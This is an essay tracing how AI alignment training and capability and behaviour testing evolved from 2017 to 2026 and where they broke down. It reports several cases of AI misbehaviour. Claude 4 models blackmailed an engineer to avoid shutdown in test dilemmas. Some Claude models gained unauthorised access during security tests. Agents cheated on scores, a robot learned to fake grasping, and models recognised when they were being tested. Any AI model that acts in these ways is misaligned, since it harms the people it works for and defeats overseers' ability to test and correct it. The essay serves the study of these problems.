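The armies Kuo studied hurt themselves by dropping methods that still worked. AI developers have been more cautious. Since 2022 they have kept one main method of alignment training and built others around it, so they train each new model with a method that researchers devised for much weaker ones. Researchers disagree about how long this can continue.

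### How people's judgments became a reward

Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and reward, so someone has to define success. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices in place of a written definition. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a formula but easy to recognise. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better attempt in each pair. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach the robot the backflip.

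The same research exposed a weakness. A simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw only the camera image, so the training rewarded behavior that looked like grasping.

OpenAI applied the method to language models with InstructGPT in March 2022. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, treats InstructGPT's three steps as the standard form of RLHF. The developer first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people. People then rank the model's own answers, and the developer uses these rankings to train a second model, the reward model. Finally, the developer trains the first model by reinforcement learning, guided by the reward model's scores.

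The reward model gives each answer a number. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these chances fit the choices people made. The scores therefore predict which answer raters would prefer, and no step in the procedure checks whether that answer is true.

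RLHF was very effective on the models of the time. People preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call RLHF a default ingredient of language-model training because it costs little and also makes models more useful to customers. They list two strong assumptions behind it: that raters can recognise good work, and that the reward model represents the raters faithfully.

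### Replacing the human judge

Developers have tried to relax the first assumption by replacing or assisting human judges. In 2022 Anthropic introduced AI feedback, in which a model compares answers using a written "constitution" of principles. This is cheaper than human rating and can cover harder tasks. It has worked even when the judge and the model in training started out as the same model. But Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration with a judge substantially weaker than the model it judged.

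In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. A model of about GPT-2's ability stood in for the human supervisor and labelled examples, making some mistakes. The researchers then trained the far stronger GPT-4 on those labels. On language tasks GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. One explanation is that the strong model picks up simple patterns that the supervisor got right. The effect grew when the researchers encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own predictions, but it did not appear on every task.

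A developer could in principle repeat this, with each model generation helping to supervise the next. Whether this works depends on how large each jump in capability is, because a model that is much weaker than its successor may be unable to provide useful supervision.

### Seven techniques and the weaknesses they share

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques against seven conditions that might cause them to fail. One condition is that models become extremely capable or improve in a sudden jump.

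| Technique | How it works | Expected to hold under that condition? |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People judge the model's answers | No: people cannot judge work far beyond their own skill |
| AI feedback | A model judges the answers using written principles | No: after a sudden jump the judge may be too weak |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No: after a sudden jump the supervisor may be too weak |
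| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | No: at some level the judge can no longer follow |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Yes: it works on whatever inside the model drives the behaviour |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the result | Yes: the person governs which skills the model learns |
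| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Doubtful: goals might emerge anyway, and a system without them could still do harm |

Dung and Mai mark Scientist AI as unclear in their summary but count it as a failure in their discussion. The two techniques that pass, iterated amplification and representation engineering, have other problems. Iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task, which at some point becomes too hard for people. It withstands extreme capability partly because it may never produce an extremely capable system. Researchers apply representation engineering after a model has acquired its abilities, so a model that had already learned to deceive might fool it.

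The four clear failures also differ in how much they depend on the speed of progress. RLHF fails once models are capable enough, however gradually they get there. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are mainly vulnerable to a sudden jump, so a developer who increases capability in small steps has a better chance of keeping them working.

Developers normally use several safeguards together and hope that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai show how much this depends on the safeguards failing for different reasons. Suppose a developer has ten safeguards, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing, and a catastrophe requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the same conditions defeat all ten, the chance is one in ten, and a single safeguard that fails once in a hundred times would be safer.

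Even a little overlap in what causes safeguards to fail removes most of the benefit of having several. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats every safeguard at once, the total risk is about 1%, a hundred million times the figure for independent failures. The US Navy's torpedo tests failed this way because the depth recorder and the torpedo made almost the same error.

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share almost all their weaknesses and need the fewest extra resources to use. All three are vulnerable if a model learns early to fake good behaviour, or if judging a task is not much easier than doing it. Dung and Mai think debate and representation engineering would complement each other better. In their table, the only weakness these two share is that training might generalise dangerously to new situations, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

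The paper describes its analysis as exploratory and contains no experiments. It also leaves out testing and monitoring, which may fail for different reasons. Its conclusion about generalisation is useful because researchers can partly check it on existing models, which isn't true of most of its other conclusions.

### The dispute over before and after

In July 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, described a "sharp left turn" in AI development. He expected that at some point a system's abilities would start working across many fields at once, but the good behaviour it had learned in training would not. He argued that learning tends to make a system more competent everywhere because bad predictions and plans are corrected when they fail, while nothing comparable corrects its goals. His example was human evolution, which selected people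 for having descendants. It gave people abilities general enough to reach the Moon, but they did not adopt having descendants as their overriding goal, and they invented contraception.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky divide this problem into a before and an after. Before, AI is too weak to defeat humanity, so developers can study its failures and correct them. After, AI could defeat humanity, and a failure would leave nobody to correct it. Every method therefore has to work after the change without having been tested under those conditions. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch. The AI problem is a harsher form of Michael Howard's, since many armies that lost their first battles had time to recover.

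The argument holds even if capability grows gradually. The last step, however small, takes a model from a situation where rebellion would fail to one where it might succeed, and a model that cares about winning might behave differently in the two. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the second kind of situation "dangerous inputs". His plan first makes a model follow instructions where rebellion could not succeed, and then has to extend this behaviour to dangerous inputs.

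In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted that developers have to get the first critical attempt right but argued that they can learn useful things beforehand. They can produce alignment failures on a small scale and test remedies. He thought that if capability also grows in steps, developers can use each model to anticipate the next one's problems. But he worried that nothing would force them to solve the problem before they went ahead.

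Critics of the pessimistic view can also point to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which argues that, on several measures, models have become better aligned as they have become more capable. It says alignment is still improving even though people can arguably no longer supervise models reliably at scale, which might have caused alignment to level off. The main reason it gives is that models have not shown very significant scheming or collusion, so developers can use some models to monitor others.

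The essay is less reassuring than this suggests. Its graphs illustrate the writer's intuitions, not data. It also argues that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and that dishonesty and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) remain unsolved. If models began to scheme, alignment would become hard even to measure, because models can often detect what situation they are in.

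Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, accepts much of the optimists' evidence but is less reassured by it. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned because researchers have so far faced only the easy versions of alignment problems. When a model misbehaves, a person can still read what it did, see what is wrong and try another fix. The misaligned models found so far mostly stated their bad intentions in their written reasoning.

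He had given three possible sources of catastrophic misalignment in early 2024, with rough probabilities, and now reviewed them:

- Learning to predict text might by itself produce a model with harmful goals. He had put this at 5–10% and lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models had not shown it.
- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned from text. He had put this at 10–15%. It has happened, but in forms that were easy to detect.
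- Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might reward models for gathering money and power. He had put this at 20–25%, still considered it the most worrying, and thought developers had barely begun such training.

The two essays disagree about whether people can still supervise models. Hubinger says they can, by reviewing the models' work directly, while *Four fake graphs* says that reliable supervision at scale is arguably no longer possible. Both may be right, because a person can check one long record of a model's actions but not millions of such records. The essays also differ about handing alignment research over to AI. Hubinger considers this a very good plan as long as people keep working on the hard parts too. *Four fake graphs* doubts that current models are aligned well enough to take over the work.

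The record so far supports the critics' claim that methods can carry over from one generation to the next. It cannot refute Soares and Yudkowsky, whose claim is about models nobody has built yet. Hubinger's position seems the most careful, because he identifies which conditions have changed and which have not.

### Why training for conversation failed agents

The clearest recent case of an outdated training practice comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. Some, including Anthropic's then-newest Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*.

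The researchers considered whether the training had rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that it had a gap, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations. That had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat, but in the tests the model worked as an agent, reading email and using tools. The researchers think that in situations its safety training hadn't covered, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude.

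They then compared remedies. Each test gave the model an unethical way to reach its goal. The rates below are averages across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
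| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising users on the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or lower |

Training on examples of correct behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Examples that also gave good reasons helped far more. Training on conversations in which the model advised users worked as well as the largest set of examples with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools. The results depended on the quality of the reasoning. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

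Training on scenarios like those in the test also meant that the test no longer measured how effective the training was, because scores improved more than behaviour did. Anthropic had trained two released models this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from the test.

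In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents also change the effect of later training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of their intended character.

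The improvement survived later reinforcement learning, which matters because developers do so much of it. But Kutasov and colleagues used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so they did not test whether good character survives training that works against it. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. They also worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale, though Anthropic has seen improvements in every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards.

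### What reinforcement learning teaches besides the task

Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks might have the opposite effect if it taught a model to aim at the reward itself. In everyday use, the answers that earn a high reward are mostly the ones users want, so such a model would look well aligned. The difference would appear only when the answer that earned the most reward was not the one users wanted, which can happen in a new situation.

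*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research and elsewhere, gives a mathematical account of which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and why. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that variety helped alignment. When they added tool descriptions to safety exercises, the model's behaviour as an agent improved faster, even if it never needed the tools. The findings are compatible if variety strengthens whatever general habit the training rewards. That habit may be good judgement in safety exercises, but doing whatever scores well in a large set of automatically graded tasks.

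The balance between the two kinds of training therefore matters, and it has changed quickly. Lambert reports that large developers now run reinforcement learning across about a million task environments, and that overall it uses more computing than the initial training on text. Much of this may still consist of short tasks, unlike the long real-world projects that worried Hubinger. But his optimism depended a good deal on his observation that little training on such projects had taken place, and that observation was a year old by the end of 2026.

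### Weaker models that train stronger ones

If AI can do alignment research, it might revise methods as fast as models change. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents as researchers on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of the user and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and trying them on a small model with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip.

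The agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 60% to 80% on a test closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined several tests so that failing to improve on any one of them reduced the total to zero, and they rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one test hidden from the agents.

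The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large (4.5 times for deception), and the gains held. But when agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over, which is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding about training too close to the test.

This is direct evidence that a training method can still work when the model changes. But even the larger models in these trials were weak by 2026 standards, and people or ordinary software could still judge their answers, so the experiment did not test the condition under which Dung and Mai expect problems.

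The agents also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The study found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

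In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 sets of training examples on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

A weaker model thus helped to align a stronger one, as weak-to-strong generalisation requires, but the two were close in capability. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on an index of general capability, and Opus 4.8 scored 158. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Chen and colleagues used the same audit to guide the search and to produce the final score. They did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

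They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each trial would take far longer than half an hour. An automated researcher also needs a test to work towards, and nobody can write a test for a failure nobody has noticed.

### Anthropic's December assessment

Jack Lindsey is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), an account of the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

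Lindsey's judgement seems to contradict what Kutasov and colleagues reported in May because the two describe different things. Kutasov and colleagues selected the best of many training sets and measured them on particular tests. Lindsey gives a general judgement about training in practice, including the attempts that failed. He wrote it after a difficult summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic blamed weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were deliberately running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, but their alignment training should still have applied.

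Lindsey's team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely, but it now gives more weight to work that can help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of bad behaviour and predicting how training will shape a model. One reason is that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Dung and Mai expected methods that work on a model's internals to hold up best as capability grows, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider its monitoring tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

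### Which practices lasted

RLHF has remained in use since 2022 as one part of a longer process. Lambert still lists training on people's preferences among the three main methods for turning a text predictor into a useful model, alongside imitation of good examples and rewards for answers that software can check. Written principles have also remained in use, and their role has widened. In 2022 Anthropic used its constitution to guide a model that judged answers, and by 2026 it was also teaching the constitution to its models directly.

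Safety training made up almost entirely of conversations worked until models became agents, then failed even though no one had carried it out badly. This is the closest parallel in this record to doctrinal failure. Anthropic found the problem in tests and changed the training within a few model releases, much faster than most armies have revised a doctrine. It could do so because the failure was easy to see and did little damage, two conditions that Soares and Yudkowsky expect to disappear.

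After Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic also stopped training its released models on scenarios copied from this test. It still considers this kind of direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a single trick for getting around a model's rules.

Debate and iterated amplification have no comparable record. As of October 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained with either. Weak-to-strong generalisation has worked in experiments, but researchers have tested it across a large capability gap only where they already knew the right answers.

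## 2023 to 2026: capability tests that became too easy

If a model is too weak to do serious harm, a developer can release it without knowing how well its alignment training works. From 2023, the leading developers relied mainly on this inability argument. By early 2026, some of the most important tests had become so easy for models that they could no longer support it.

### Why developers argued from inability

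The argument suited the models of 2023. A developer worried about cyberattacks could give a model the tasks an attacker would have to complete, along with tools and several attempts. If the model failed even the easier tasks, the developer did not have to show that the model had good intentions or that nobody could get around its safeguards, which are both much harder to prove. The argument also fitted the safety frameworks that developers began to publish that year, which required stronger protection only once tests found a dangerous ability.

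The weak point of capability testing was that a model's failure on a test cannot quite prove that it lacks the ability. In December 2024, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a mild case of this when it moved its tests to new software. It ran five models on the same tasks with the old and new software, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old. The differences were small, but a tester who had used only the new software would have underrated both models.

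The AI newsletter Transformer published a forecast that inability arguments would soon fail. A developer cannot argue that a model is unable to do something once the model has done it, so these arguments were bound to fail eventually if models kept improving. But they can also fail earlier, when the available tests become too easy to show what a model cannot do. METR's measurements are the best-documented example of this.

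### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025 METR introduced the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

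METR fits a curve to these results. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−b(log *h* − log *t*))). The chance is one half when *t* equals *h* and higher for shorter tasks. The number *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. The people METR timed were new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee, not by someone who already knows the project.

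The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This made the measure a popular way to track progress, but it also meant that any fixed set of tasks would soon become too easy.

### The enlarged suite filled up within weeks

In January 2026 METR enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73 and removing 15. The removed tasks were generally confusing, wrongly scored or easy to pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of these 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

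The larger suite gave more precise results. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. But the new tasks also changed the results for older models, lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. The estimate of how long horizons had taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR warned that even the larger suite had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do.

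On the new suite, time horizons doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024. At that rate, the longest horizon would grow from Opus 4.5's figure to 30 hours in a little over seven months, and METR had no task longer than 30 hours.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and now puts its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. By then the leading models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% range for Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought this was much too low.

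On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had not yet published horizons for several other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### Why five long tasks cannot separate two models

A made-up example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a suite has only five tasks near the top of its range, each of which takes a person 16 hours. One model has a horizon of 12 hours and another a horizon of 60. Set *b* to 0.6 and use logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of length counts as one step. (METR uses natural logarithms, which only changes the scale of *b*.)

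| | Horizon of 12 hours | Horizon of 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on each task | 44% | 76% |
| Expected successes out of five | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Chance of exactly three successes | 27% | 25% |

The second model's horizon is five times as long, but on average it would complete fewer than two more tasks than the first. The two models would be about equally likely to complete exactly three of the five tasks.

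Only new long tasks would add much information, because repeating a task often gives the same result. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This uncertainty matters most for an inability argument, which depends on the upper end of the range. Because the range went up to 66 hours, a developer could not have used it to show that Opus 4.6 was unable to do week-long tasks.

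### The trend is firmer than any single figure

In March, METR (2026) checked how much its results depended on its own choices, just after correcting a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few tasks about making code or models perform better, which Opus 4.6 seems especially good at. Training on the public tasks could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that the model had not trained on them.

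A model could also do better on the tests and get a lower horizon, because of how the curve is fitted. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched it further to the right.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimated lengths fall within a factor of four. It thinks this uncertainty probably makes the best models' horizons look too long. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%.

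The same reanalysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason for caution about the trend: across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

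METR thus had a fairly good estimate of how fast models were improving, but a much less reliable one of how capable the newest model was. A safety framework depends on the second estimate, because its rules take effect when a particular model reaches a threshold. A developer could still have used the trend to estimate when its tests would probably become too easy, and started work on new ones in time.

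### Sixteen researchers in place of a test

Anthropic faced this problem with Opus 4.6. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could do this, and they said no. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the company's judgment on automated research rested mainly on this survey.

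The survey had some value. Researchers at Anthropic know what the job involves and can watch a model attempt parts of it, so their judgment is probably a better measure than a set of short programming tasks. Their answer also matched most outside opinion at the time about how much of a researcher's job AI could take over. But 16 people are a small sample, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. A yes-or-no question also gives little idea of how close the model was.

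Anthropic's researchers were better placed to judge the work than Bomber Command's crews because they could see it. But they could not report on abilities nobody had tried to use.

Later judgments were based on more evidence, but much of it was not public. In September 2026, METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

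METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

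Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on the removed evidence. Outside readers can reanalyse METR's public time-horizon data, as Fithian did, but they have to take much of this assessment on trust.

### Cyber ranges, April to December 2026

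Cybersecurity tests became too easy in a different way, because models clearly passed them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models try to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised that network.

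The hardest range simulated a hardened company network with no planted way in. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models could defeat a company whose security staff were watching. It still counts strongly against an inability argument, and the institute thinks it supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level that assumes a serious danger.

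This is a better outcome than METR had with Opus 4.6, because the range detected the ability it was built to detect. But testers cannot use a network that two models beat every time to tell whether the next model is better, unless they add active defenders or other obstacles. Models progressed from the weakly defended range to the hardest in less than eight months, which gives some idea of how long a harder test may stay useful.

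### Longer tasks and open-ended work

Evaluators have tried several replacements. One is to write longer tasks, but having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. It would also take months, and models would improve in the meantime.

METR published a new round of measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts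 the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The open-ended tasks were still too hard for the models. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar result from Epoch AI, a research group that tested six models on its own everyday work. None of the models met its standard for an employee, including the two that led its general capability index.

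These results show that models have not yet reached the top scores on some tests, but they support only a narrow inability argument. A model that writes poor evaluations may still be able to break into a network, as the institute's ranges showed in the same year. These harder tests also take longer to grade, because nobody can check the answers automatically, and the results depend on the judges' skill.

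### Trials with people

Another approach is to measure how much a model helps people with real work. In a randomised trial, METR found that AI models of early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers. A follow-up suggested that newer models made developers faster, but METR concluded that the method had become unreliable. Greater capability had changed how developers worked, which undermined the trial's design. Some developers declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to do it without help, so the follow-up probably understated the benefit. Many had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task a less meaningful measure.

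Trials with people can still provide evidence that automated tests can't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that AI help made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. This is more convincing than a model's score on written questions, because most novices may be limited by their practical skill. But the study appeared in February 2026 and tested models from mid-2025, so its reassuring result applied to models that developers were already replacing.

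### From inability to safeguards

A developer can also accept that its model may be dangerous and argue that safeguards will prevent the harm. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, warning that the model's abilities could be dangerous in the wrong hands and adding classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and stop the main model from responding. Developers have also changed the thresholds in their frameworks as models approached them.

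A safety argument based on safeguards can still hold when a model becomes more capable, unlike one based on the model's inability to cause harm. But the safeguards need testing, and these tests have the weakness that Barnett and Thiergart described. Testers can show that a classifier can fail by finding a way around it, but if they find none, a more persistent attacker still might. Anthropic expects such attempts, because people could make money from cyberattacks with a model this capable.

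The safeguards also have to be in place wherever the model runs. Classifiers that screen customers' requests give no protection if someone steals the model and runs it without them. The classifiers are designed mainly to stop people from misusing a model. If the model itself might act harmfully while doing legitimate work, the developer has to rely on behaviour tests and monitoring.

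## 2024 to 2026: models that recognise tests, and written reasoning that reveals less

Developers test a model's behaviour before release and monitor it afterwards, often by reading its chain of thought. By the end of 2026 both practices had become less reliable. They are also linked, because evaluators often discover from a model's reasoning that it has recognised a test.

### What a behaviour test assumes

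A capability test only needs the model to perform as well as it can, but a behaviour test needs it to act as it would in real use. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) splits this second requirement into two assumptions. The first is that a model's answers to written questions predict what it will do as an agent with tools, and the second is that its behaviour in some situations predicts its behaviour in others.

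In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. An agent in a real office would find the same news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would point out that the email mattered or offer a choice of two answers. The questionnaire could therefore give misleading results even if the model didn't know it was being tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

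Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that test results can also depend on whether a model reasons before answering. He trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, it behaved worse as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass tests with reasoning on and then behave worse in use.

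### How evaluators measure evaluation awareness

In 2024, Claude 3 Opus showed an early sign of evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. During a retrieval task, it remarked that someone might have inserted a passage "to test if I was paying attention". Researchers have since tried to measure this ability, most simply by asking models about it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) contains 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each record and answers up to five questions, such as whether the exchange met a real need or measured the model's performance. The record's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

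The results are AUROC scores (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real record, counting a tie as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always scores the test record higher gets 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6).

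The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google, and from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic. Anthropic's increase partly reflects model size, because the comparison is between a small older model and a large newer one.

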